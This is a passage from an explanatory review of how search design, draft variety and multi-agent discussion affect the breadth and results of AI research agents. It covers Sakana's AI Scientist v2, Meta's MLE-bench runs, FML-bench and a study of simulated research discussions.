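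*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) gives some evidence on how the prompt affects the spread of proposals. The study generated 1,000 ideas with version 2 and recorded which benchmarks, or standard tests, they planned to use. When the prompt included the best published score on each benchmark, 350 ideas named a benchmark, and they clearly favoured those with high scores, which tend to be easier. Without the scores, 308 ideas named one, and the choices were spread more evenly. The study measured the variety of benchmarks rather than hypotheses, and very different hypotheses can use the same benchmark. Still, it shows that one extra piece of information in the prompt can steer many separately generated proposals towards similar choices.

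### The search pattern borrowed from AIDE

Once version 2 has an idea, it writes and improves the code to test it. The search pattern comes from AIDE, a coding agent for machine learning tasks such as Kaggle's data science competitions. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, treat such a task as an optimisation problem. If S is the set of all possible programs and h(s) is the score of program s, such as its accuracy on held-out data, the goal is to find

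$$s^* = \arg\max_{s \in S} h(s)$$

that is, the program with the highest score. AIDE stores every program it has tried as a node in a tree, with a link to the program it came from. A fixed rule decides what to do next:

1. **Draft.** If the tree has fewer than the chosen number of first attempts, write a new program from scratch.
2. **Debug.** Otherwise, if a program has failed and has not used up its allowed number of repairs, try to fix it.
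3. **Improve.** Otherwise, take the best working program and change one thing about it, such as the optimiser, so that the change in score shows the effect.

The model receives a summary of earlier attempts when it writes new code. Each draft starts its own tree, so a run is technically a forest. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) describes AIDE runs of 30 nodes as forests.

AIDE's results are good evidence that the pattern finds better programs. In OpenAI's MLE-Bench, a set of Kaggle competitions, AIDE running on GPT-4o earned a medal in 8.7% of attempts, compared with 4.4% for the next-best agent on the same model. Only the best program counts in a competition, so a search can ignore most of its branches without hurting its score, as long as it picks the right one.

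### Four stages, each with its own tree

A research paper needs more than a high score, so Yamada and colleagues divided the work into four stages. A manager agent decides when each stage ends.

| Stage | What the system does | When the stage ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary investigation | Writes first implementations of the idea | A basic prototype works |
| 2. Tuning | Varies settings such as the learning rate | Training is stable and the code runs on at least two datasets |
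| 3. Research agenda | Carries out the main experiments | The computing budget runs out |
| 4. Ablation | Removes or changes components to see which ones matter | The computing budget runs out |

At each node, a language model writes a plan and the code, and the system runs the code. If the code crashes, the system marks the node as buggy. Otherwise, it plots the results, and a model that can read images criticises them. The system also marks the node as buggy if a plot has a missing legend or an unclear label, so a sound experiment can need repair only because of its plots.

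The system then picks several nodes to extend at the same time. With a preset probability it picks a buggy node to debug, and otherwise it picks a working one to improve. Among working nodes it uses best-first selection, always extending the most promising node found so far. A language model chooses that node based on the results, how training went and the quality of the plots, because research questions often lack the single score that AIDE could rely on.

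In the tuning and ablation stages, the system keeps a record of the settings and ablations it has tried and avoids running them again. It also repeats the best experiments with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, to estimate how much the results vary by chance.

At the end of each stage, a language model picks the best node, and the next stage's tree grows only from that node. Yamada and colleagues limited one stage to 21 nodes and each of the other three to 12, for a total of 57. If a run reaches these limits, at least 36 of its nodes descend from a single first-stage node.

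### A tree with three drafts and twelve nodes

The following example uses AIDE's rule, with one worker, three drafts and a budget of twelve nodes. The idea being tested is that an extra penalty during training will help a network handle new combinations of familiar parts. The accuracies are invented.

| Node | Step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft A: penalty on the network's input representations | 62% |
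| 2 | Draft B: penalty on its internal memory | 60% |
| 3 | Draft C: penalty in a different type of network | Crashes |
| 4 | Debug C | 55% |
| 5 | Improve A | 64% |
| 6 | Improve node 5 | 63% |
| 7 | Improve node 5 in another way | 66% |
| 8–12 | Improve the best node so far, each time in A's branch | Up to 70% |

A's branch receives nine of the twelve nodes, C's two and B's one, regardless of what the later improvements achieve. Once debugging is over, the leading branch keeps its lead until the budget runs out. Its best score can't fall, because a failed change leaves the earlier program in the tree, and the system never extends B or C, so their best scores can't rise.

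All eight improvements went to A because its first attempt scored two percentage points higher than B's. If changes to A add one point each on average, and changes to B would have added three, eight improvements take A from 62% to 70% but would have taken B from 60% to 84%. Even four would have brought B to 72%. Concentrating on the leader is efficient if first attempts are a good guide to final results, but if they mainly show which draft happened to have sensible settings, the system may never find the better approach.

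Version 2 differs from this example in ways that could help or hurt B. The blogger codepointer reports in *Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature* that the released code runs up to four workers by default. Each one drafts a new root, debugs a failed node or improves the best working node not yet processed. If three drafts work, the first round of improvements could reach all of them. Later, the four best unprocessed nodes may all be in A's branch, which would then occupy every worker. The first stage also ends when a prototype works, so B may get no improvement at all before the system picks one node and leaves the others behind.

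### More drafts and occasional random choices

More drafts would give the search more starting points, but only if the drafts differ. The lopsided model in the first section, which gives the same answer half the time, would produce about 2.4 distinct approaches on average in three drafts and about 3.9 in six. Six drafts would leave six of the twelve nodes for debugging and improvement, instead of nine. All the remaining improvements would still go to a single branch, though it would be the best of a larger group.

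Occasional random choices address the other half of the problem by sending some effort to branches that are behind. Suppose the system has a 25% chance of picking a branch at random in each of the eight improvement steps, and otherwise extends the leader. B and C together receive about 1.3 steps on average, and B has a 50% chance of getting at least one. If the system picks a random node instead of a random branch, the average falls to about 0.8, because most of the nodes belong to A.

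Random choices are more useful early in the search than late. At node 5, B is two points behind, and one good change could put it in front. By node 12 it could be nearly ten points behind, and a single improvement would rarely be enough.

The tendency to stay with the leader is not specific to version 2. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) argues that research loops guided by a metric tend to settle on small refinements of their current best result unless something outside the loop gives them direction. This is a general argument, not a test of Sakana's system. Researchers at Meta have used 11,000 agent runs to measure whether more varied drafts improve results.

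### Branches of one idea

More drafts and random choices would make the tree broader, but they would not add research ideas. The 2026 article by Lu and colleagues shows a tree from one run. The run tested whether slowing down the features that neural networks learn fastest would stop them from relying on shortcuts, such as recognising a digit by its colour. The root node built a set of coloured digits. Other nodes fixed a crash, balanced the colours across the digits, adjusted the strength of the method, and added photographs of faces and birds. The ablations changed details such as the length of a warm-up period. All the nodes helped to test the same idea, and none proposed another way to deal with shortcuts.

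Version 2's tree search can explore several hypotheses, but only within a single idea. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (2025) calls these "parallel hypotheses". The line between an idea and an implementation isn't sharp, and drafts A and B in the example could count as two hypotheses about where in the network a penalty helps. A tree may contain several of this kind. But the search can't drop the penalty and test whether better training data would solve the problem, because the idea is part of the instructions used to generate the tree.

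Variety can therefore enter or leave the process at several points, and only the first affects how many research ideas the system has:

| Step | What varies | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Writing proposals | Research ideas | The ideas that someone chooses to run |
| First stage | Implementations of one idea | One node |
| Second stage | Settings | One node |
| Third stage | Experiments on the idea | One node |
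| Fourth stage | Components removed or changed | Results for the paper |
| Repeated runs with new seeds | Whole projects on the same idea | One manuscript |

Counting nodes or branches would therefore be a misleading way to measure breadth. The 57 experimental plans in a full run might have a Vendi Score well above 1 because they involve different datasets and settings, even though the run has only one research idea.

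An advantage of this separation is that ideas don't compete for nodes inside a tree, so a crowded branch can't push other ideas out of the pool, as a cluster of similar hypotheses can in Co-Scientist's tournament. Ideas compete earlier, when someone chooses which proposals get a tree.

### Three papers at a workshop

People made that decision in the system's best-known test. Yamada and colleagues submitted three of its papers, with the organisers' agreement, to a workshop on negative and unexpected results at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system, but they didn't know which ones.

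The system first generated roughly twenty proposals from the workshop's description, all on core machine learning topics. The team wanted more applied work, so it changed the prompt to ask about areas such as finance, farming and public health, and got about twenty more. The researchers picked two proposals from the first batch and one from the second, based on their fit with the workshop and to cover distinct research directions. They then ran the full system several times on each idea and submitted the best manuscript for each.

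One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the acceptance threshold and in roughly the top 45% of submissions. It tested a training penalty like the one in the worked example and found that the penalty didn't help. The team withdrew the paper, as it had agreed beforehand. The other two papers, on mislabelled training data and on detecting crop pests, fell below the threshold.

This was the first paper written entirely by AI to pass peer review. It is good evidence of the quality of the system's best work in early 2025, but not of its typical work. *XScientist* (2026) warns against reading one success in three as an unbiased success rate, and Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions. At that rate, three average papers would get at most one acceptance about 22%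 of the time, so the result doesn't clearly show whether the three were better or worse than average.

The test provides less evidence about breadth. The three topics are far apart, but the researchers chose them partly for that reason, and the pest paper exists because they rewrote the prompt. The forty proposals contained at least three directions that experts considered distinct. Yamada and colleagues don't report how similar the proposals were, so the other 37 could have been variations on those three or 37 further directions.

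The successful project also became narrower as it went through the tree. The original proposal included tests on two standard datasets for combining familiar parts, on translation, and on turning questions into database queries, as well as comparisons with other methods. The finished paper used only synthetic arithmetic problems. Reviewers asked for more tasks and other types of network, and the team suggested applying the penalty to the network's internal memory, which was draft B in the example. A tree search should be well suited to preventing this loss of breadth in testing one idea.

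### What the 2026 results add

The journal version, which appeared in *Nature* in March 2026, says that both the 2024 design and the later one produce diverse ideas, but the main text reports no measure of that diversity. It reports the quality of finished papers, as scored by an automated reviewer that predicts conference decisions about as well as human reviewers do. Scores rose with newer base models. They also rose with more nodes per tree, though by less than one point on a ten-point scale.

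The second result supports searching deeply, because every extra node goes to the same idea. It also shows why a designer who wants high scores might accept less breadth. A system with 120 nodes can give 30 to each of four ideas or 5 to each of twenty-four. If papers with 30 nodes score higher on average, the four ideas will look better, even if the best idea was among the twenty it didn't try.

The workshop test involved a similar trade-off. If the team ran each of its three ideas four times, at up to 57 nodes a run, it could have used up to 684 nodes, enough to give each of the forty proposals 17. Seventeen nodes wouldn't produce a finished paper, but they might often produce a working prototype and a first result. The team could then have chosen its three ideas based on experiments instead of proposals, though it would have had fewer nodes left to develop them.

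## Meta's 11,000 agent runs: whether variety in early plans improves results

A tree search like the AI Scientist's spends most of its effort on whichever branch leads early, so if the first drafts all take the same approach, later improvements will probably keep to it. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents do better when their first drafts are more varied. The team, mostly from Meta, analysed 11,000 agent runs on machine learning competitions. In a follow-up experiment, they told some agents to make their drafts similar, and those agents won fewer medals.

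### Kaggle competitions as a test

The competitions come from *MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark of 75 tasks chosen from 5,673 finished contests on Kaggle. Kaggle is a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. One task is to build a model that recognises threats and insults in online comments. An agent gets the task description and the data, writes and runs code for up to 24 hours, and submits predictions for a test set. It earns a bronze, silver or gold medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the human entries. The medal rate is the share of runs that earn any medal.

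Audran-Reiss and colleagues used six base models: OpenAI's o3 and two sizes of its gpt-oss, Meta's Llama Maverick and CWM, and Mistral's Devstral. They paired each model with two scaffolds that differ in how they choose which program to extend, and ran each combination 10 to 20 times per task with different random seeds. The runs produced about 1.2 million search nodes and took 264,000 GPU hours, or roughly 110 nodes and one day on one GPU per run.

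### Entropy of the first five drafts

Each run starts with up to five drafts. The team recorded the kind of model each draft planned to train, such as a convolutional network (common for images), a transformer (common for text) or boosted decision trees (common for tables). It then computed the entropy of these kinds. If three of five drafts plan a convolutional network, one a transformer and one boosted trees, the entropy is

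$$H = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.95$$

The effective number of kinds is therefore about 2.6. The study uses base-2 logarithms, which turn 0.95 into 1.37 bits but don't change the effective number.

The entropy of five drafts can't exceed 2.32 bits, the value when all five differ. The agents in the study's main chart score between about 2.5 and 4.5, so these figures must pool drafts from many tasks. Pooling can make an agent look more varied than it is. An agent that always planned five convolutional networks for images and five sets of boosted trees for tables would be counted as using two kinds of model, although it considered only one for each task.

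A second measure avoids this problem by counting the distinct kinds of model among the first five drafts for a single task. The average was 3.5 for o3 and the two gpt-oss models, and 2.8 for the other three.

The scaffold also affects variety. Meta compared its own greedy scaffold with AIDE, the coding agent whose search pattern Sakana borrowed. With o3 as the base model, 70% of AIDE's drafts planned to use either boosted trees or a convolutional network, while the four most common kinds of model made up 68% of drafts in Meta's scaffold. The difference was larger for specific models. Two, LightGBM and EfficientNet, accounted for 43% of AIDE's drafts, while nine models made up that share in Meta's scaffold.

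### A correlation across two groups of models

Agents with more varied drafts tended to win more medals. The correlation between entropy and medal rate was 0.57, so a straight-line fit accounts for about a third of the variation in medal rates. The correlation was higher for the percentile an agent would have reached among human competitors (0.66) and for a score scaled between the worst and best human results (0.72).

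The probability of such a correlation arising by chance would be less than one in a trillion if the points were all independent. But each point is one agent's performance on the full set of tasks, so there are about 150 points, and they come from only twelve combinations of model and scaffold. They also form two clusters. The agents running on o3 and gpt-oss are high in both variety and medals, and those running on the other three models are low in both.

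A gap between two clusters can produce a strong correlation even if variety makes no difference within either one. Stronger models may know more methods and also write better code. However, Chen and colleagues found that in open-ended research proposals, stronger models wrote better individual proposals but added less and less variety.

### Agents told to repeat themselves

The controlled experiment removes this problem because every agent in it ran on the same base model, DeepSeek R1. Audran-Reiss and colleagues ran two scaffolds ten times on each of the 22 tasks in MLE-bench lite, a subset made up of the benchmark's low-complexity tasks. By default, the prompts encourage variety in three ways:

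- They list the earlier drafts, so that the model can avoid them.
- They ask for a simple idea first, then for moderately complex ones, and finally for advanced ones.
- They tell the model to consider a different aspect of the solution each time.

For the low-variety agents, the team removed the complexity levels and the request for different aspects. It kept the list of earlier drafts but told the model to propose similar ideas.

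The change worked as intended. The normal agents used no more than two kinds of model in 40% of tasks, and the low-variety agents did so in 70%. Performance fell on every measure:

| Measure | Greedy, normal | Greedy, low variety | Monte Carlo, normal | Monte Carlo, low variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medal rate | 45.5% | 38.6% | 47.0% | 38.6% |
| Runs with a valid submission | 98% | 92% | 98% | 90% |
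| Score scaled to human results | 89% | 83% | 91% | 82% |
| Percentile among humans | 64 | 60 | 65 | 60 |
| Elo rating | 1004 | 998 | 1017 | 982 |

The medal rate fell by 6.9 percentage points for the greedy scaffold and 8.4 for the Monte Carlo one. The effect was smaller in the Elo ratings, which are based on head-to-head comparisons of the agents' scores. The normal greedy agent was rated 6 points above its low-variety version, so it should beat that version about 51% of the time. For the Monte Carlo agent, the gap was 35 points, so the normal version should win about 55% of the time.

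Medals can exaggerate small differences, which is a good reason to look at the other measures too. In about half of the 22 competitions, the best human score is less than 3% better than the score needed for bronze, so a slight improvement can be enough to win a medal.

### When five drafts fail together

Much of the drop in performance came from the fall in valid submissions, mainly in two competitions on text normalisation, the task of turning written forms such as "12 kg" into the words a person would say. The low-variety agents kept trying to use the language model T5 and ran out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other drafts to fall back on. Audran-Reiss and colleagues estimate that these two competitions account for around half of the lost medals.

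Variety seems to have had little effect on the percentiles of runs that made a valid submission. If runs without one count as zero, dividing the average percentile by the share of valid runs gives the average for valid runs alone. For the greedy scaffold, this is about 65 with or without variety. For the Monte Carlo scaffold, it is 66 for the normal agent and 67 for the low-variety one. The same calculation for medals leaves a gap of four to five points between the normal and low-variety agents. This adjustment is rough because the failed runs are concentrated in two tasks, but it suggests that variety did more to prevent complete failure than to improve solutions that already worked.

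Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of making any given approach work, and an approach that fails once will fail every time. Five drafts that use the same approach then produce at least one working program 60% of the time, while five drafts that use different approaches do so 99% of the time. If a better agent has a 95% chance with each approach, variety raises the success rate only from 95% to nearly 100%.

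This kind of insurance should therefore matter less now. In the main study, no agent won medals in more than about 30% of its attempts across the 75 tasks. *Pro² Agent* (November 2026) reported a medal rate of 76.0% on the same tasks, using one run per task and up to 48 hours. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expected such progress. They suggest that variety will remain useful because it lets a capable agent explore more of the possible solutions, but they found this benefit hard to test while so many programs were failing.

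### Removing the encouragement without asking for repetition

Unlike the normal agents, the low-variety agents lacked some of the encouragement to vary and were told to propose similar ideas. In an experiment in the study's appendix, the team separated these two changes by removing all three features that encourage variety from the greedy scaffold without asking for similar ideas. At the usual settings, the medal rate was 45%, almost the same as the 45.5% with the features in place.

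The agents in the appendix also no longer started with a simple draft that was likely to run, and they did just as well without it, so its loss doesn't explain why the low-variety agents did worse. The result also means that the harm came from the instruction to repeat ideas, not from the lack of encouragement to vary them. A designer can conclude that forcing drafts to be alike is harmful, but not that adding prompts for variety to an ordinary agent would win more medals.

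The study doesn't report how varied the drafts in the appendix were. The three features may have little effect on variety, or they may increase it without improving results.

The same appendix tests temperature, a setting that controls how often a language model picks less probable words. Across five values from 0.05 to 2, the medal rate stayed between 44% and 46%. Only the Elo rating clearly rose, from 983 at the lowest temperature to 1030 at the highest. Audran-Reiss and colleagues suspect that temperature also changes how well the model writes code, which would hide any benefit from more varied ideas.

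An instruction to repeat ideas could have side effects, which the team acknowledges are hard to track. The team recommends using one model to propose ideas and another to implement them. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) separates these roles on MLE-bench, but it tests the effect of better ideas rather than more varied ones.

### Greedy, Monte Carlo and evolutionary search

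A search starts from the drafts, and the search policy then determines which program the agent works on next. In July 2025, much of the same group compared three policies in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025). The paper treats an agent as a search policy combined with a set of operators, the steps that write, repair and revise programs. This lets the researchers change one while keeping the other fixed.

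Greedy search, AIDE's policy, always improves the program with the best score so far.

Monte Carlo tree search also gives credit to branches it has rarely tried. Starting at the root, it moves down the tree by choosing the child v of the current node u with the highest value of

$$h(v) = Q(v) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v) + \varepsilon}}$$

Q(v) is the average score of the programs tried in that branch, rescaled to between 0 and 1. N counts visits, c sets the strength of the exploration bonus, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. When the search reaches a node with no children, it writes up to five new programs from that node, scores them, and updates the averages and visit counts of all the nodes above them.

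Suppose branch A averages 0.7 after nine visits and branch B averages 0.5 after one. With c at 0.25, the value the team normally used, A's bonus is 0.13 and B's is 0.38. Adding the bonuses gives A 0.83 and B 0.88, so B gets the next attempt, whereas greedy search would probably stay with A. B's bonus shrinks with each visit, so the search returns to A if B doesn't improve.

Evolutionary search keeps a fixed-size population. It picks parents with probability proportional to score, then either improves one or combines two. The offspring replace the weakest members.

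Toledo and colleagues first ran the two more elaborate search policies with AIDE's operators, and neither improved on greedy search. Setting c to 0, which removes the exploration bonus, gave only slightly different results from setting it to 0.25 or 0.75. The team concluded that the operators were the bottleneck. If the step that revises programs can't turn a neglected draft into a good solution, revising that draft more often achieves little.

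The team then wrote new operators, which raised the medal rate on the 22 tasks from 39.8% to 45.5% with DeepSeek R1 and greedy search. Replacing greedy search with Monte Carlo search added only another 1.5 points.

The appendix experiment suggests that the three features in the new operators that encourage variety explain little of the improvement. Without those features, the greedy agent kept almost all of its advantage over AIDE. The new operators also prompt the model to reason at greater length, so it writes about twice as much text, which could account for more of the gain.

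### Scores too noisy to guide a search

Agents choose between programs by their validation scores, which are computed on data held out from training, but medals depend on a separate test set. Toledo and colleagues found that choosing the final program by its test score instead would have raised the share of runs that won medals by 9 to 12 percentage points. Submitting the three programs with the best validation scores and counting the best result recovered about ten points, so keeping several candidates is useful when the score used to rank them is unreliable.

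*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) argues that this noise also distorted the comparison of policies. The earlier agents split the data in their own ways and reported their own scores. A lucky split or a bug in the scoring code could make a poor program look like the best one, and the search would then build on it. The researchers fixed the data splits in advance and had a separate program compute the scores. Between 24 and 72 hours, their new agent rose from the 71.8th to the 76.0th percentile with this change, but stayed at about the 57th without it.

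When scores were reliable, evolutionary search clearly outperformed a version in which eight workers repeatedly started from scratch without seeing earlier attempts. Its percentile was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72, compared with 64.0 and 65.2 for the version without access to earlier attempts. The policy for choosing what to build on can therefore matter a good deal, although this experiment only compared building on earlier work with not doing so, and did not test greedy or Monte Carlo search.

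The result also doesn't show that protecting weaker candidates helps, because the evolutionary rule strongly favours the best programs. It ranks the N programs in the population, with r = 1 for the best. At the team's settings, a program's chance of being picked as a parent is proportional to (N − r + 1)⁵. In a population of ten, the rule picks the best program 45% of the time, the second best 27%, and one of the bottom five 2%.

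The same study provides some indirect evidence that variety helps. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared eight GPUs with one at the same total computing time, the eight-GPU version was slightly worse at first but 7.5 percentile points ahead after 144 GPU hours. They attribute this to the varied set of programs that it builds early on. They did not measure that variety, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

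Independent attempts do better in some other settings. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared purpose-built evolutionary systems with two simple methods: sampling many separate programs, and sampling in rounds that build on programs that ran. At equal budgets, at least one of the two matched or beat the evolutionary system in every setting. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) found that independent sampling often matched evolutionary search with far less text.

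### A test in which variety made no difference

*FML-bench* (2026) provides the best evidence against a general benefit from variety. Zou, Lam and colleagues tested six agents on 18 machine learning research tasks, such as making a model fairer or getting it to forget part of its training data. All six used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, so differences in base model strength could not create a false link between variety and performance. Each agent attempted each task three times, with 100 steps per attempt.

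The number of distinct solution families per valid step had effectively no correlation with the final result (0.012). Agents did slightly better when they moved further from the original program and slightly worse when they scattered their changes in many directions. AI Scientist-v2's tree search had the highest average improvement, 0.193 on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible scores. Autoresearch, a simple greedy program that keeps a change only if it raises the score, averaged 0.192.

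Variety may have a modest effect despite the near-zero correlation. Zou and colleagues pooled all the tasks, and the typical improvement ranged from almost nothing on one privacy task to more than 0.79 on the forgetting task. Differences that large between tasks can obscure the effect of variety within a task. Zou and colleagues also measured variety in the code over the whole run, whereas Audran-Reiss and colleagues measured it in the first plans.

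The two studies are also compatible if variety mainly protects against total failure. In FML-bench, every agent starts with a working program and tries to improve it. The agent can't end up without a working program, so it has less need for five different drafts.

Variety seemed to help when improvements were hard to find. Autoresearch ranked first on tasks where small changes often raised the score, but sixth on tasks where most changes failed. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts greedily and opens several branches once progress stalls. Its average score of 0.208 was the highest of any agent, though the lead was small and the team designed the agent after studying the others on the same tasks.

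### From a choice of model to a scientific hypothesis

*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which presents a system for writing research proposals, cites the Meta study as showing that the diversity of an agent's ideas predicts its performance on MLE-bench. The correlation does show this, but an idea for a Kaggle competition is much narrower than a research proposal. In a competition, the question, the data and the measure of success are fixed, and the agent mostly chooses among established methods. Five drafts with five kinds of model would count as completely varied, but they would not differ as much as hypotheses about liver fibrosis, which can disagree about what causes the disease.

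The study also measures variety only by the type of model, so two drafts with the same type count as identical even if they prepare the data in very different ways, which a Kaggle competitor would care about.

Testing is also far cheaper on Kaggle. An agent can run all five drafts in a day and keep the one that scores best, so an unusual draft adds little expense and is judged by its results. In Co-Scientist, a language model screens the hypotheses before anyone tests them. If one of five hypotheses is right and a laboratory can afford only one experiment, a model that does no better than chance will pick the right one 20% of the time. More varied hypotheses would not improve those odds unless the model could recognise the good ones.

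The advantage of not failing all at once should carry over better. Five proposals to block TGF-β at different points could all fail if the protein turns out to be the wrong target, much as the low-variety agents' drafts failed together when T5 didn't work. A laboratory that can test several hypotheses would be safer if it included one about the gut, even if the judge rates it slightly lower. The benefit could also be larger than on Kaggle, where the agents already made a valid submission in 98% of their normal runs. By contrast, half of the leukaemia drugs that Co-Scientist proposed failed in the first laboratory tests.

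## Ten thousand research proposals: what happens to variety when agents talk to each other

The agents in Meta's experiments worked alone, but many hypothesis generators have several agents discuss an idea, in the hope that agents with different roles will contribute different ideas. Chen and colleagues, who checked the Vendi Score against expert judgment, tested this in April 2026. They collected more than 10,000 research proposals from simulated discussions and concluded that interaction often makes proposals more alike. They have good evidence of this in groups that follow a leader, but much weaker evidence that larger groups waste variety.

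### How the discussions worked

The 20 topics came from the 2025 call for papers of ICLR, a machine learning conference, and include reinforcement learning, causal reasoning and robotics. In a typical run, three agents talk for four rounds. They take turns, read what the others have written and can search the literature. In the fifth round, one of them writes a proposal with a hypothesis, a method and a plan for experiments. That agent is told to build on specific points from the discussion. Most runs used DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model that is now far behind the best.

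The team ran 50 independent discussions per topic in each setting, which gave 1,000 proposals per setting. Each discussion ended in a single proposal, so the main scores measure how much proposals differ between discussions, not how many ideas came up along the way.

Chen and colleagues scored the proposals on four measures: the Vendi Score, the mean pairwise distance, how rarely three-word phrases recur, and structural disorder. Structural disorder is 1 − φ, where φ is the average cosine similarity between each proposal's embedding and the mean of all the embeddings. It agreed with the expert annotators in 82% of comparisons, about as often as mean pairwise distance did.

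Structural disorder adds little to mean distance, however, because the two are nearly the same quantity. If every embedding has length 1, φ² equals the average similarity over all pairs, counting each proposal's similarity to itself. In a large pool, the mean distance D is therefore

$$D \approx 1 - \phi^2$$

The most varied group in the study has a φ of 0.83, which gives a distance of 0.31, the same as the published figure. Since distance can be calculated from φ, the four measures amount to three.

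### Students, leaders and experts

The first experiment varied the personas, or the roles that the prompts assign to the agents. A language model rated 60 proposals from each kind of group for quality on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Group | Vendi Score, all topics pooled | Vendi Score within a topic | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three first-year PhD students | 8.08 | 2.76 | 7.88 |
| A senior leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 2.29 | 8.03 |
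| A senior expert, a mid-career researcher and a student | 6.08 | 2.53 | 8.32 |
| Three senior researchers without separate roles | 5.57 | 3.09 | 7.95 |
| An AI researcher, a biologist and a medical researcher | 4.65 | 2.20 | 8.50 |

In the study's main comparison, the students' pool of proposals scored 8.08 for variety, 74% higher than the interdisciplinary experts' 4.65, but the experts' proposals scored only 0.6 points higher for quality. The students' proposals scored higher for feasibility (7.95 against 6.42) and lower for novelty (6.48 against 8.02). The group with the most varied pool therefore wrote the least novel proposals, which illustrates why novelty can't stand in for breadth.

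The headline figures pool the proposals from all 20 topics, so they partly measure how much a proposal on robotics differs from one on learning theory. The interdisciplinary group was bound to do badly on that measure because it brought biology and medicine to every topic and was told to fuse the two in the method it finally proposed. Words such as "clinical", "biological" and "bio-inspired" were among the most common in its titles.

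A scientist usually gives a system one research goal, so the scores within a topic are more relevant. Within a topic, the students' lead over the interdisciplinary experts shrinks from 74% to 25%. The difference is probably real, because when the team repeated the test with GPT-5.1, the students scored 2.87 and the experts scored 1.66.

Like other Vendi Scores computed from embeddings, these figures are better for comparing groups than for counting ideas.

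### Expertise without a leader

Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to authority. In the leader-led groups, a senior expert opens each round, sums up and assigns each collaborator an aspect of the topic. In one discussion of neuroscience, the leader asked one collaborator to explore brain imaging and the other to consider its limitations. Neither suggested another direction, and the final proposal was about brain imaging. In a student group on causal reasoning, the first speaker chose its own problem, asking how researchers can check their assumptions when they don't know the true causes.

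In the transcripts, collaborators opened with phrases of agreement such as "Building on" in about 61% of leader-led sessions, and with phrases of disagreement in fewer than 1%. Their contributions had an average similarity of 0.63 to the leader's opening, compared with 0.44 to the first speaker's opening in student groups. The collaborators also wrote less, at 337 words per session compared with the students' 1,203, so part of the difference could come from having less space to move away from the opening.

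In an appendix, Chen and colleagues test the effect of expertise separately from hierarchy. They ran groups of equals, with either all senior or all junior agents, and gave them either directive or open-ended instructions. The senior groups produced slightly more varied proposals, with an average Vendi Score of 3.02 against 2.89 for the junior groups, and the style of instruction made no clear difference. The researchers conclude that expertise reduces variety only when combined with hierarchy.

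This fits the leader-led groups well. Three senior researchers without a leader scored 3.09 within a topic, compared with 2.29 for a leader with two collaborators. The gap was 18% to 26% at all three temperature settings tested. But hierarchy doesn't explain the interdisciplinary group, which had no leader and still scored lowest. Its fixed fields and the instruction to fuse them seem a better explanation.

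The 0.13-point advantage of senior over junior groups is less certain. Both the leaderless senior groups and the leader-led ones scored 0.3 to 0.5 points higher at temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0 than at 0.7. Lowering the temperature normally makes a model's output less varied, so the higher scores at 0.3 are unexpected. The runs at 0.7 came from an earlier batch, and differences between batches may be larger than the senior groups' advantage.

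The appendices also give conflicting scores for the group of three senior researchers without separate roles. Several give 3.09, but a comparison with mixed models implies 1.66. The group would be the most varied of the five within a topic at 3.09 and the least varied at 1.66. The lower figure almost exactly matches the GPT-5.1 interdisciplinary group's score, so it may be a mix-up.

### From three agents to seven

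Chen and colleagues also enlarged the groups from three agents to seven. The Vendi Score rose from 3.09 to 3.32, with increases in 17 of the 20 topics, but variety per agent, which is the score divided by the number of agents, fell from 1.03 to 0.47.

Variety per agent falls because the score is divided by the number of agents. A group of seven still writes one proposal, and the pool still contains 50 proposals per topic, so there is no reason to expect the score to grow in proportion to group size. If the four extra agents had made no difference to the score, variety per agent would have fallen to 0.44.

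Larger groups are still an inefficient way to increase variety. Seven agents take more than twice as many turns as three and raise the score by about 7%. The turns used in 50 discussions among seven agents would be enough for about 117 discussions among three. Those extra proposals might well cover more ideas, but the study didn't test this.

### Writing before talking

People often produce fewer ideas in a brainstorming group than they would separately, partly because they can't think of ideas while they listen to others. The nominal group technique addresses this by having people write down their ideas before they discuss them. Chen and colleagues tried this technique with agents, along with a format that splits the agents into new random subgroups every round and lets each agent read only its own subgroup's contributions.

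The study recommends both because they preserve some independence. Blind writing gave the most varied ideas at the start of a discussion, and subgroups had the highest rate of substantive criticism later on, according to a language model that scored the turns. But ideas that appear early may not reach the final proposal. Two appendices compare blind writing with a discussion in which every agent sees everything from the start, and the final proposals were less varied after blind writing:

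| Group and base model | Everything visible | Blind writing first |
|---|---|---|
| Three senior researchers, DeepSeek-V3 | 3.13 | 2.67 |
| Three first-year students, DeepSeek-V3 | 2.24 | 2.20 |
| Interdisciplinary experts, GPT-5.1 | 2.82 | 2.53 |

The fully visible discussion was more varied in all 20 topics for the senior researchers, but the difference was too small to be meaningful for the students.

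Working separately may help people more than it helps copies of one model, because people know different things. Three agents with the same base model and nearly the same prompt are likely to all write down the idea the model produces most often. An agent that can read the others' ideas has a chance to avoid them.

The results still give blind writing some support, since with GPT-5.1 it scored higher than the study's standard discussion format, which got only 1.66. The paper describes both that format and the fully visible one roughly as agents speaking in turn, so it's hard to tell why their scores differ so much. Subgroups also reduced variety with OpenAI's o1-mini, though that comparison mixes different personas.

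### Spreading out inside a discussion, converging across discussions

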